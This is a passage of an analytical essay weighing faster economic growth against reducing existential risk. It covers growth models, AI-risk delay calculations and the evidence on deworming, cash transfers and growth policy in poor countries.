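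Mourrat suggests that value might instead be a small power of GDP, such as GDP^0.1. Each tenfold increase in GDP would then multiply value by 1.26. This formula and the logarithm look similar over a lifetime but diverge later. After 10,000 years of 3 percent growth, GDP has risen tenfold about 128 times. The logarithm has gone up by about 128 equal steps, while GDP^0.1 has grown to about seven trillion times its original size.

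This difference matters to Alice's choice if the growth intervention raises GDP by 1 percent rather than raising value directly. If value is the logarithm of GDP, it rises linearly even when GDP grows exponentially forever, and the four-month head start adds only about seven parts in a trillion to the value of the future. If value is GDP^0.1, the head start permanently raises value by about 0.1 percent. That is slightly less than the 0.11 percent from the existential intervention, so Alice would change her mind. With a power as small as 0.1, growth would also reach the physical limits sooner, because GDP would have to grow by 34 percent a year for value to grow by 3 percent.

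Mourrat doesn't know how anyone could establish which formula is right, but he argues against the logarithm. If we created an identical copy of our whole world, GDP would double, but its logarithm would rise by only a small fixed amount. He finds it bizarre that a second world full of people would add so little. He expects the copy to multiply value by some factor, perhaps less than two if originality has some value.

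A commenter removed the puzzle by treating value as population multiplied by well-being per person. If everyone has an equal share, the formula is:

value = population × log(GDP per person)

Copying the world doubles the population and leaves GDP per person unchanged, so value doubles, as the total view implies. We can therefore accept that each person gains less and less from extra income without accepting that extra people add almost no value, so the puzzle is no reason to prefer GDP^0.1.

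In the formula, value could grow exponentially either because the number of people does or because each person's life keeps getting better by a steady percentage. The commenter mentioned some speculative ideas for the first, including baby universes and computers that use almost no energy, but knew of no proposal for the second. If the population can grow only with the cube of time, and well-being only with the logarithm of income, then value grows at most with the fourth power of time, even if income per person grows exponentially for ever. Bob's conclusion would still hold in that case.

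Both factors could still become very large. Ord notes that the Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets, and that our best experiences are so much better than our average ones that lives could improve a great deal if we had such experiences more of the time. He thinks the average century could be a billion times as valuable as ours, or more. But at 3 percent a year, value would grow a billionfold in about 700 years.

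### Would a gain made today last?

Even if value keeps growing exponentially, Alice still has to show that a gain made today will last an extraordinarily long time. At 3 percent growth, about 95 percent of the value humanity ever creates comes in the final century, so a 1 percent lead that disappears before then is worth almost nothing as a share of the total.

In Mourrat's example, Alice should choose growth only if the lead has more than a one in nine chance of surviving until the end. If an event that would wipe out the lead is equally likely every year, its annual probability must be below about one in 45 billion.

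The commenter who raised the example of self-replicating probes thought that events such as their launch would largely determine the value of the future, whatever happened to growth beforehand. But under exponential growth, Alice keeps her entire 1 percent if the launch and everything after it happen four months sooner, because value grows by 1 percent in four months.

The objection works only if something other than the general level of progress determines the launch date or what happens afterwards. A treaty might set the date, for example. Mourrat himself suggests that if advanced civilisations expand through space, we will eventually meet one much more advanced than our own, and that our future will then probably depend little on what we could do before. In that case, Alice's lead may well be lost.

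Tarsney describes more generally how long-term benefits can fail. An improvement might not last, or the world might have made the same improvement later anyway. He calls events that cancel a difference in either way "exogenous nullifying events". His models concern lasting differences between two states, such as whether an intelligent civilisation exists, and he sets growth speed-ups aside because they don't put the world into a state it would never otherwise have reached. But the benefits of faster growth can fail in the same two ways. The benefit in Bob's plateau fails in the second way, because the world would reach the same level four months later without the head start.

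Preventing extinction does better on that test, although Tarsney allows that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and that a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation people had saved.

### What each side has to assume

Alice has to assume that people will keep creating exponentially more value until shortly before the end, even though the matter available to them grows at most cubically. If her intervention works by raising GDP, she also has to assume that well-being compounds as GDP grows, and strongly enough for a 1 percent rise in GDP to be worth more than the reduction in risk. The lead also has to last throughout that time. Bob can reach his conclusion if any one of these assumptions is false, provided the future is long.

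The length of the future therefore matters to their disagreement, because exponential growth until the end is much more plausible if the end is near. If humanity will come to an end in 5,000 years, value could grow at 3 percent a year until then without reaching the point where Karnofsky's atoms run out. Alice's lead would have to last only 5,000 years, and she could tolerate a chance of losing it as high as one in 2,300 each year.

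## Does faster growth bring the end closer?

Alice's choice also depends on what ends humanity. Mourrat assumes the end comes in 100 billion years, whatever people do. But if humanity destroys itself with something it invents, faster growth may bring that invention sooner, so speeding up growth may also change the risk that growth stops.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers what happens if we advance progress by a year and this also brings humanity's end a year closer. Suppose some technology inevitably kills everyone soon after its discovery. We would skip one year and live through the rest in the same order, only sooner, and nothing would replace the year we skipped. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better.

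In the same symbols as before, an advancement of d years now brings a loss instead of a gain:

loss with a progress-driven end ≈ v(0) × d

Suppose the final year is 100 times as valuable as this one. A four-month head start then gains the equivalent of 33 years like this one if the date of the end is fixed, but loses four months like the present ones if the end is progress-driven. Alice's 1 percent gain came entirely from extra time at the end, so it disappears when the end is progress-driven, and she should choose the existential intervention.

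Ord's examples of a fixed end are the sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcanic eruption. His examples of an end brought on by progress include nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He doesn't estimate which kind is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He complains that people who study the value of progress rarely ask how humanity will end. Economists often miss the problem because they assume that progress continues for ever, so there is always more future to bring forward.

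The end could also move by less than progress does. If each extra year of progress brings it forward by a fraction f of a year, the net gain is:

((1 − f) × v(T) − v(0)) × d

If the final year is 100 times as good as this one, faster progress is worthwhile as long as f is below 0.99. The same formula applies if f is instead the probability someone assigns to a progress-driven end, provided they expect the final year to be equally good either way. So uncertainty about how humanity will end doesn't by itself make faster progress a bad bet. But f could also be greater than 1. If a year of progress brought the end forward by two years (f = 2), humanity would lose the equivalent of 101 years like this one.

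All of this assumes that the end is certain and that faster progress changes only its date. Faster progress could also change the chance of a catastrophe, and even a tiny change could matter more than the year lost in Ord's calculation. Ord considers, for example, whether progress brings forward technologies that protect us from natural threats, but he doubts that there is much natural risk to remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Getting perfect protection a year sooner would then raise the chance of survival by at most about one part in a million. If the future would otherwise last a million years, that increase is still worth roughly one average year of it, which is probably much better than a year at today's level.

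### Passing through danger faster

On the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky argued that faster development is probably safer, even though it creates some dangers. It may let someone design a highly dangerous pandemic sooner, but it also brings forward the means of managing one, so less time passes between the threat and the response. He expected many of the worst risks to be ones nobody has yet imagined, and thought a richer and more capable world would handle them better.

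Karnofsky allowed, as an exception, that slower development could be safer if people had identified a risk before the technology existed and had a promising plan that needed time. He knew of no compelling example when he wrote.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed this general line of argument. In *On progress and prosperity*, Christiano (2014) argued that people create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change humanity's future, so progress brings forward the problems and the ability to cope with them at almost the same rate. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would have made the nineteenth century much more pleasant, but the same events would have followed, 100 years early. He thought changing which kinds of progress come first was far more important than speeding up all of them together.

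Whether Karnofsky or Christiano is right depends on how a technology causes risk. Suppose an invention creates a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe every year until people develop a defence, which takes 50 years. The total risk is about 10 percent. If everything happens twice as fast, the defence takes 25 years and the total risk is about 5 percent, which fits Karnofsky's argument. Now suppose instead that the act of invention has a one-off 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Doubling the speed doesn't change that risk, which fits Christiano's argument.

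Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the risk from having a technology "state risk" and the risk from developing it "transition risk". Their simplest model includes only state risk, so the yearly chance of catastrophe, or hazard rate, depends only on the level of technology. If X is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X).

If the hazard rate doesn't fall towards zero quickly enough, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A one-off jump in technology can't change that, but permanently faster progress sometimes can, by making the hazard rate fall quickly enough. If X is finite, a jump skips some of the dangerous years and raises the chance of survival. So in this model, faster progress can't make long-run survival less likely, even when it raises the hazard rate for the next few decades. Permanent stagnation would make catastrophe certain,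 because humanity would never leave the dangerous stage. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation* states the claim most boldly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

This could greatly change Bob's calculation. A 10 percent risk over a century is roughly 0.1 percent a year. If that is a state risk which technology will eventually end, ending it four months sooner raises the chance of survival by about 0.034 percent. The existential intervention would then be only about three times better than growth, rather than the 330 million times Bob had found. Almost all of the growth intervention's value would come from its effect on risk.

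However, that comparison uses Mourrat's generous assumption about how much growth the money buys. If spending 0.1 percent of world GDP brings everything forward by nine hours, as Ord's rough cost estimate implies, it raises the chance of survival by about one part in a million. The existential intervention is then about 1,000 times better.

### Can a richer world buy its way to safety?

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up some consumption for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky products. Their formula is:

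hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people actually enjoy. As an illustration, they set α to 1 and β to 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves too. They assume that β is greater than α because otherwise nobody could make the world safer without consuming less and less.

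The planner cares about the future but discounts it. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption, so the planner spends heavily on safety and the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. It is one possible basis for the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives.

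In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the benefits of extra consumption diminish fast enough. Economists often measure how fast they diminish with a number called γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and rises without limit. Survival requires a γ above 1, which makes utility approach a ceiling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they call a central estimate from macroeconomics.

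In one illustration of the model, the hazard rate is 0.1 percent today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-run survival is then about 65 percent. A sudden 10-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the hazard rate is higher immediately afterwards.

The planner is the least realistic part of the model. Real governments compete with each other, pay for safety that mostly benefits foreigners, and sometimes take risks because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Extra wealth doesn't solve those problems, and a country can spend it on weapons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of growth, and cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that existing policy is far from optimal.

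They also give an example in which faster technological progress is disastrous. Suppose that safety tools improve on a set schedule, whatever happens to the rest of technology, and reduce the hazard rate in proportion to the square of time. If the danger from technology grows more slowly than time, humanity has a chance of surviving. If an acceleration makes the danger grow faster than time, catastrophe becomes certain. So the reassuring result requires safety to speed up along with the rest of technology.

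Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. According to a forum summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he objected because the model made risk depend on consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology. If they do, a society could limit its consumption and still be in danger. The 2024 version makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that this answers his objection.

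Transition risk is harder for them to deal with. Speed makes no difference if each invention's chance of causing a catastrophe doesn't depend on how many others arrive at the same time, but it increases the risk if inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together. A planner's safety spending can change this, because some measures, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, protect against many experiments at once. But every laboratory has to pay separately for other measures, such as safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula exaggerates the savings.

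In the discussion on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubted that the argument holds if the peak of risk is very high, as it may be with advanced AI. A high peak alone doesn't refute the simple model, because faster growth still shortens the time people spend there. A high peak does matter if people can use the time before it to lower it. The commenter thought most people worried about existential risk were trying to do something like this, by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument gives no reason to oppose that, and they say it is not a case against regulating risky technologies.

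The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes more cautiously that some positive rate of technological growth typically minimises existential risk, and that this rate "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, though a particular technology could still be advancing too fast.

### AI as a source of both growth and risk

The same AI systems might make growth much faster and also end it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models a society that can use an AI to grow by 10 percent a year, at a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. He made up the risk figure for illustration. The society chooses in advance how many years to use the AI. It then faces all the risk at once, and if it survives, everyone consumes at the new, higher level for ever.

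After T years of use, consumption has risen by a factor of e^(0.1T) and the chance of survival is e^(−0.01T). Society therefore chooses T to make this as large as possible:

expected utility = e^(−0.01T) × u(c)

Here c is consumption after the AI has had its effect, with today's level set at 1, and u(c) is the utility it gives each person. Population size and the discount rate don't affect the choice, because they multiply the value of every outcome equally.

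To find the best stopping point, Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, so it is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

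With log utility, the function that matches the American figure is 6 + log(c), using the natural logarithm. Its value also equals the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, so society should continue until it reaches 10. At that point log(c) is 4, which means that people consume about 55 times as much as today. This takes 40 years, and by then the chance of extinction is about one in three. The gamble is worth taking on these assumptions because a 67 percent chance of 10 has an expected value of 6.7, compared with 6 without the AI.

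Stronger risk aversion changes the result. If γ is 2, the matching function is 7 − 1/c. Utility is again 6 today, but it can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows. The same 40-year gamble would be worth only about 4.7, so society should refuse it. It should also refuse any other gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, however rich the survivors would be. The best choice is to use the AI for about four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57 percent with a 4 percent risk of extinction.

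Both functions give the same answer if the risk is 2 percent a year. The AI would then be worth using only while a year of life was worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never start using the AI.

A ceiling on utility is a kind of plateau, and the two functions differ much as Alice's and Bob's views do. Estimates of γ come mostly from choices people make at existing incomes, so they are weak evidence of how people would value 55 times as much income. The ceiling might also rise. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post about Jones's paper, mentions Trammell's suggestion that new products could let an infinitely rich person live better now than one could have 1,000 years ago.

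Jones's second model spreads consumption over time and lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI. Society either adopts AI permanently, facing a one-time risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Even if AI made consumption infinite immediately, the highest risk worth accepting would be about 7 percent when γ is 2 and 2.6 percent when γ is 3. With log utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable.

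Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than infinite wealth does. If AI raises growth to 10 percent and also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk when γ is 2 goes from 4.9 to 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. With very little discounting, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because in this model a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also gives a version without permanent population growth, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive. A utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for that.

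On the total view, these figures depend on having room for the extra people. If land or energy limits the population, longer lives mean fewer births and the total may hardly change. Jones also compares adopting the AI now with never having it. If people can wait for a safer version, they lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime.

### Adding a pause

The forum extension of Jones's model allows society to wait. It first assumes that the economy grows 2 percent a year when AI is not running, and it spreads the risk over the period of use. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10 percent AI growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the best period of use then falls from 37 years to 15. People have less reason to accept the risk of AI when they will get richer without it.

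The post then considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI would raise growth to 30 percent. Pausing improved the future only when the benefits of extra consumption diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the cut in risk was the larger one. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the future's discounted value, while in other cases pausing lost around 0.4 percent. Risk-averse societies gained less from a pause because they would use the AI only briefly and so had less total risk to remove.

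The post originally found that if society could choose how long to pause, it usually shouldn't pause at all. A correction in August 2025 said that the original code had identified the best choice only among nearby options, not overall, and that some pauses were worthwhile under the new code. The original result is therefore not good evidence against pausing. Even the corrected model assumes that risk falls automatically while society waits, and the post acknowledges that a pause would need accompanying safety research.

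### What would repay a two-year delay?

Slowing AI became a practical proposal in 2026. In January, Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thought world-transforming AI could be two years away. In September, he called on the industry to slow down and asked for "an extra year or two". Part of the case for delay is that governments don't speed up when AI does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello. This resembles Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of acceleration ending in disaster, in which technology speeds up but safety efforts don't speed up in response.

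Suppose that advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction when it arrives, and that delaying it by two years would also set all other progress back by two years. The second assumption overstates the harm from delay, since most other work would continue. The table shows how large the loss from the delay would be on the total view, and how far the risk from AI would have to fall to offset it.

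| Assumption about the future | Share of value lost | Fall in AI risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau lasting 100 billion years, fixed end | 2 parts in 100 billion | 2 billionths |
| Same plateau, in a shrinking universe | 4 parts in 10 billion | 4 hundred-millionths |
| Same again, plus other existential risks of 0.1% a year that AI would end | 0.2% | 0.18 |
| 3% growth until a fixed end | 5.7% | 5.5 |
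| Progress-driven end that also comes two years later | None | None |

The third row is the most important for someone with Bob's view of the future. If advanced AI would protect humanity from other existential risks, each year of delay means another year without that protection. Bostrom's exchange rate allowed a delay of over 10 million years for a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk, but under the third row's assumptions the same reduction justifies a delay of only about 11 years. If AI would do nothing about other risks, the second row applies and almost any safety gain is enough to justify a delay.

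A fall of 0.18 points looks achievable. If each year of waiting cut the risk by about 10 percent, a rate the forum extension uses, a two-year delay would lower it from 10 percent to about 8.2 percent. That is ten times the fall needed, though nobody has measured the real rate. Alice would need the risk to fall to 4.5 percent, so she should reject a delay that lowered it only to 8.2 percent, if the end is fixed.

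The delay also has to slow the less careful developers. In his January essay, according to Semafor's summary, Amodei urges democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. If careful companies waited and a less careful rival reached advanced AI first, the risk could rise above 10 percent, and on Bob's view the delay would then make the future worse. Some people alive today would also die before AI could help them. That loss is small compared with the whole future, but it counts for much more on the present-people view.

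## Do poverty programmes speed up long-run growth?

Daniel doubted that the leading poverty programmes would be good ways to speed up long-run growth, because GiveWell had chosen them for benefits that appear within a couple of decades. How much this matters depends on how closely short-term benefits correlate with effects on long-run growth.

Suppose there are 100 possible programmes, and their short-term benefits have a correlation of 0.5 with their effects on long-run growth. If both follow a bell curve, the best programme for growth will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on growth, and the one with the largest short-term benefits only about 1.25. If each standard deviation means a tenfold larger effect, the programme chosen for its short-term benefits will do about 18 times less for growth than the best one. But it will still do far more for growth than the typical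 programme, so Daniel's argument is compatible with bednets doing a good deal for growth.

In the discussion under *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, Daniel supported his argument with rough calculations by Christiano. They suggest that good traditional philanthropy returns about 10 times its cost, while the best opportunities probably return 100 to 1,000 times. Most of these best opportunities are research projects that contribute to long-term technological progress.

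Mourrat replied that Christiano had counted only the price of saving a life. GiveWell recommends bednets and deworming partly because it believes that children who grow up without malaria or worms become more productive adults. Daniel accepted that this might remove most or all of the force of the calculations, but still thought that anyone who believes health programmes are the best way to speed up growth has to show it.

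Mourrat was also uneasy about the form of the argument because it let people count good evidence of short-term success against a programme, even though effective altruism began with a demand for evidence. He preferred a "sweet spot" of work that points in the right direction and whose success can be judged fairly soon. Daniel answered that he did not object to measurement, and that his argument would not apply if GiveWell had searched for the best way to speed up growth and settled on bednets.

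Mourrat and Daniel ended up with similar views. Mourrat agreed that someone with a distant goal should pick a series of nearer targets, and that nobody had picked health programmes as steps towards long-run growth. Daniel said he would change his mind if there were good economic models in which better health in poor countries permanently raises their growth rate, together with evidence that those countries have the most room for sustained increases.

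### What better health does to incomes

Deworming is the health programme with the best-known evidence on adult earnings. Researchers in Kenya introduced it in random order at 75 schools with 32,565 pupils, so some children were treated for more years than others. *The economic consequences of selected maternal and early childhood nutrition interventions*, a review of studies from 2000 to 2013, reports a follow-up of about 7,500 of the pupils as adults. Those who had been treated worked 12 percent more hours a week and earned 20 percent more. According to *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, after ten years the women who had more treatment were 25 percent more likely to have attended secondary school, and the men who had more treatment worked 17 percent more hours.

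Researchers have argued over whether mass deworming does this much good, a dispute known as the "worm wars". Several systematic reviews found no average effect on nutrition or education, while an analysis that pooled more trials found that treated children gained weight. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* shows how close the two sides' estimates have since become. One recent review estimates an average weight gain of 0.11 kg and another 0.13 kg, and they differ mainly in whether the margin of error includes zero. Trials that treated only children with confirmed infections found large benefits, so a programme that treats everyone should do less good on average where few children have worms. These findings don't establish how far the earnings results from one Kenyan programme apply elsewhere.

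History offers some support. In the 1910s, the Rockefeller philanthropies paid for a campaign against hookworm in the American South. *Deworming and Development* describes a study that compared places with more and less hookworm before and after the campaign. The study implied that persistent childhood infection lowered adult income by 40 percent, and that worms accounted for 22 percent of the income gap between South and North in 1900. The same article estimates that deworming in Kenya adds over $30 to the present value of each treated person's wages, more than 100 times its cost.

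That return is in the range Christiano reserved for the best opportunities, but deworming can't absorb much money. At about $0.25 per child per year, $1 billion would pay for four billion treatments, more than one for every child in the world.

Higher earnings for treated children also don't necessarily raise a country's average income. *Disease and Development* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2007) studied the spread of antibiotics, vaccines and DDT from the 1940s onwards. Life expectancy rose most in countries where many people had been dying of diseases that the new methods could control. The paper used those earlier death rates to separate the effect of better health from other causes of growth. It found that a 1 percent rise in life expectancy increased the population by 1.7 to 2 percent but total output by much less. It found no evidence that income per person rose, probably because more people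 were sharing the same land and capital.

Bloom, Canning and Fink (2014) objected that countries with poor health in 1940 might have grown more slowly because of it. When they allowed for each country's initial health, the negative effect on income disappeared. Acemoglu and Johnson replied that their result held when they made the adjustment in the way they considered correct. Cervellati and Sunde (2011) offered a way to reconcile the evidence. They found that longer lives lowered income per person in countries where birth rates were still high, but raised it where birth rates had begun to fall.

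The economist David Weil, who reviewed this literature, called the evidence that health raises growth "relatively weak". His simulations suggested modest gains after a long delay. This falls short of the permanent rise in the growth rate that Daniel wanted. On the total view, the additional people still count as a benefit of better health, even if no one's income rises.

### What cash does to a local economy

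Cash transfers affect the economy more directly, since people spend the money. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) examined the effects of GiveDirectly giving about $1,000 each to over 10,500 poor households in western Kenya, in a study covering 653 villages. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, had co-founded GiveDirectly. GiveDirectly paid eligible households in two-thirds of the villages in some areas and one-third in others, assigned at random, so the researchers could measure effects on neighbours as well as recipients. In the villages that received money, transfers during the peak 12 months equalled about 16 percent of a year's output.

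Each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months, though the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.39. Eighteen months after the transfers began, neighbouring households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more, mostly because they earned more in wages. Prices rose by only about 0.1 percent.

How businesses responded to the extra custom matters more for long-run growth. Their sales rose sharply, but Egger and colleagues found no strong evidence that they invested more and no sign that new firms opened. The researchers suggest that many businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, so a shopkeeper or a miller could serve more people without buying anything new. That is a good reason to think the transfers did more good than their face value, but it doesn't suggest that the villages moved onto a permanently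 higher path. Spending was still higher two years after the transfers, but a 29-month study can't show whether it would be after 20 years.

### Would growth policy do better?

Someone who wanted to make poor countries richer might do better to work on their economic policies. Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020), in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, argue that this can be orders of magnitude more cost-effective than paying for programmes that researchers have tested in randomised trials. They rely heavily on the economist Lant Pritchett, who points out that such programmes explain almost none of the difference between rich and poor countries. When researchers surveyed 4,000 people in three Indian states about how people had escaped poverty, three named help from a charity or similar organisation. One named winning the lottery. (People may give themselves too much credit, as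 Hillebrandt and Halstead acknowledge, or not notice help such as iodine in their salt.)

Their main comparison is with the "graduation" approach, which gives very poor families training, productive assets and other support, and returns about $1.60 for each dollar spent. If a donor spent $1 billion on it in Ethiopia, which has about 100 million people, the gain would be $16 per person. Pritchett estimates that India's growth accelerations from 1991 and 2002 created $3.6 trillion of additional output. He supposes that the Ford Foundation gave $36 million to an Indian think tank that promoted reform. If the grant raised the think tank's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and a successful think tank raised the chance of reform by one point, the expected gain is $3.6 billion, or 100 times the grant. With more optimistic guesses of 50 and 10 points, it is 5,000 times the grant. The grant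 would match the graduation approach's return if it had about a one in 60,000 chance of causing the accelerations.

These probabilities are guesses, and Pritchett chose a country where growth did accelerate. A fair estimate would also include the cost of think tanks in countries where it didn't. A commenter on *Economic policy in poor countries* called the Indian example "simply wrong". Hillebrandt and Halstead themselves found that, under different assumptions, trial-tested programmes were about as effective as their hypothetical growth intervention.

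A deeper objection is that economists don't know how to produce growth. The economist Chris Blattman says it is very difficult to connect a growth economist's salary to somebody's life being better 40 years later. Pritchett answers that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia drew on the available evidence to change their policies in order to grow faster, and then did. It would be hard to attribute all of that growth to luck.

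But bad advice can do enormous harm. By Pritchett's estimates, the 20 largest growth accelerations were worth $30 trillion, while the 20 largest decelerations cost $35 trillion, and economists contributed to some of the decelerations. Hillebrandt and Halstead reply that critics can't claim both that advice has no effect and that it is dangerous. They are right, but a critic need only claim that advice sometimes has an effect and that donors can't reliably tell good advice from bad.

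The gains from growth may also go mostly to people who are already better off. *Inequality is a small problem for EA and economic growth*, a later forum post, originally discounted the value of growth by 90 percent for this reason. After a reader found a spreadsheet error, the discount fell to 25 percent, far too small to cancel a hundredfold advantage.

Some donors have begun to test the idea. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, at first doubted it could do anything useful about growth in poor countries. In 2023 it spent $500,000 so that Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, could advise the state of Tamil Nadu full-time with a research team. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença (2024), in *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, report that the state adopted two of the team's proposed energy market reforms,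 which they expect to lower energy prices and attract investment. Another grant paid for research and advocacy in Sri Lanka that produced 27 policy proposals.

The Tamil Nadu grant shows why work of this kind can have excellent estimated returns and still be almost impossible to check. The state has 76 million people, so a tenfold return requires a total gain of only about seven cents per person, which no economist could detect in the state's accounts. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Latham-Proença also warn that subsidising policy advice won't work in general, because politics usually holds back reform more than ignorance does.

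Philanthropic funding for economic growth in poorer countries is still modest. Open Philanthropy's *Introducing the new leader of our Economic Growth in LMICs program* gives a budget of at least $40 million over three years, shared with another funder, whereas GiveWell directed $161 million to trial-tested charities in 2018 alone.

### Catch-up growth and frontier growth

Even a successful reform in India may not be what Alice is looking for. Frontier growth comes from new knowledge, such as a better vaccine or a cheaper solar cell. Catch-up growth comes from poorer countries adopting what already exists elsewhere. Most of the gains Pritchett describes are catch-up growth, and so are the gains from deworming the American South.

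Ord expects an advance to last longer when it happens at the frontier of knowledge, technology or institutions, or in a sector that drives the others. He would be surprised if global health programmes had a significant permanent effect on progress. Suppose a poor country closes 2 percent of the gap between its income and the frontier each year. If a programme raises its income by 10 percent today, the country will be only about 0.2 percent richer after 200 years than it would have been without the programme. The programme helps it adopt technologies sooner, but it would have adopted them eventually anyway. An earlier discovery at the frontier lets every country adopt it sooner, and can also bring forward the discoveries that build on it.

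The distinction is not absolute, because a poor country that catches up can eventually add millions of educated people to the world's research effort. South Korea's income per person rose from about $1,000 to $32,500 between 1950 and 2010, and Korean firms now help to advance computer chip technology. This is probably the best argument that fighting poverty speeds up long-run growth, and it fits Daniel's concession that there might be economic reasons to favour growth in poor countries. But it supports whatever helps a whole country catch up, and giving cash to a few hundred villages is unlikely to be the fastest way to do that.

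If technological progress is what eventually ends humanity, catch-up growth is safer than frontier growth, because it makes people better off with existing technologies and so does less to bring forward a dangerous invention. This reliance on existing technologies would make poverty programmes safer, but it also makes them weak at speeding up long-run growth.

### How much of a head start could $1 billion buy?

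Mourrat got his 1 percent figure by assuming that some of the better growth investments return at least ten times their cost, so that 0.1 percent of world GDP becomes 1 percent. Under the same assumption, $1 billion becomes $10 billion, which is about 0.008 percent of the world's current annual output of roughly $120 trillion.

The size of this head start depends on whether the tenfold return comes once or every year. If the $10 billion arrives once, people have a slightly better year but no lasting head start. If it raises output by one part in 12,000 in every future year, the head start is about a day, because a world economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 25 hours to grow by that much. However, an investment that returns ten times its cost every year is extraordinary.

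A more ordinary meaning is that all the future gains together are worth $10 billion today. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that equals gains of $200 million in the first year, which then grow with the economy. Ord's rough guess that a year's advance takes a year's work from everyone implies an even smaller effect.

| What $1 billion achieves | Permanent rise in world output | Head start |
|---|---|---|
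| $10 billion of extra income, once | None | None |
| Future gains worth $10 billion in total | 1 part in 600,000 | 30 minutes |
| $10 billion a year, growing with the economy | 1 part in 12,000 | 25 hours |
| Ord's rough cost of an advancement | 1 part in 4 million | 4 minutes |

Deworming might return more than ten times its cost, but only on a small part of the money. Cash transfers in the Kenyan villages returned about 2.5 times their cost over 29 months. If the extra income comes from catch-up growth, then even in the third row the world as a whole isn't a day ahead, because the frontier hasn't moved.

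If the plateau lasts a million years, a $1 billion safety project would match even the 25-hour head start by raising humanity's chance of survival by about three parts in a billion. Alice would require much more, because she values the head start at the full 0.008 percent. For her, the project would have to lower a 10 percent risk of extinction by about 0.0075 percentage points.

### Does the argument favour saving lives in rich countries?

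If frontier growth matters most, it may also matter whose lives people save. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may have much larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. The two are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards, but Beckstead found it more plausible that saving the life in the rich country was substantially more important, other things being equal.

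Critics of longtermism, including Émile Torres, have quoted the passage as a sign that it favours the already privileged. A defender can reply that Beckstead was comparing the consequences of saving people, not the worth of their lives in themselves. This answers the charge that he thought poor people mattered less, but the comparison is still uncomfortable because someone who acted on it would let the poorer person die.

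But saving a life costs far more in rich countries, where governments typically spend about 180 times GiveWell's estimate for bednets. Output per person in the United States is roughly 100 times the average for low-income countries at market exchange rates. So if ripple effects are proportional to output, a donor still does more for the far future by saving lives in poor countries. If the effects depend mainly on frontier research, which is far more concentrated in rich countries than output is, the donor may do more by saving lives there.

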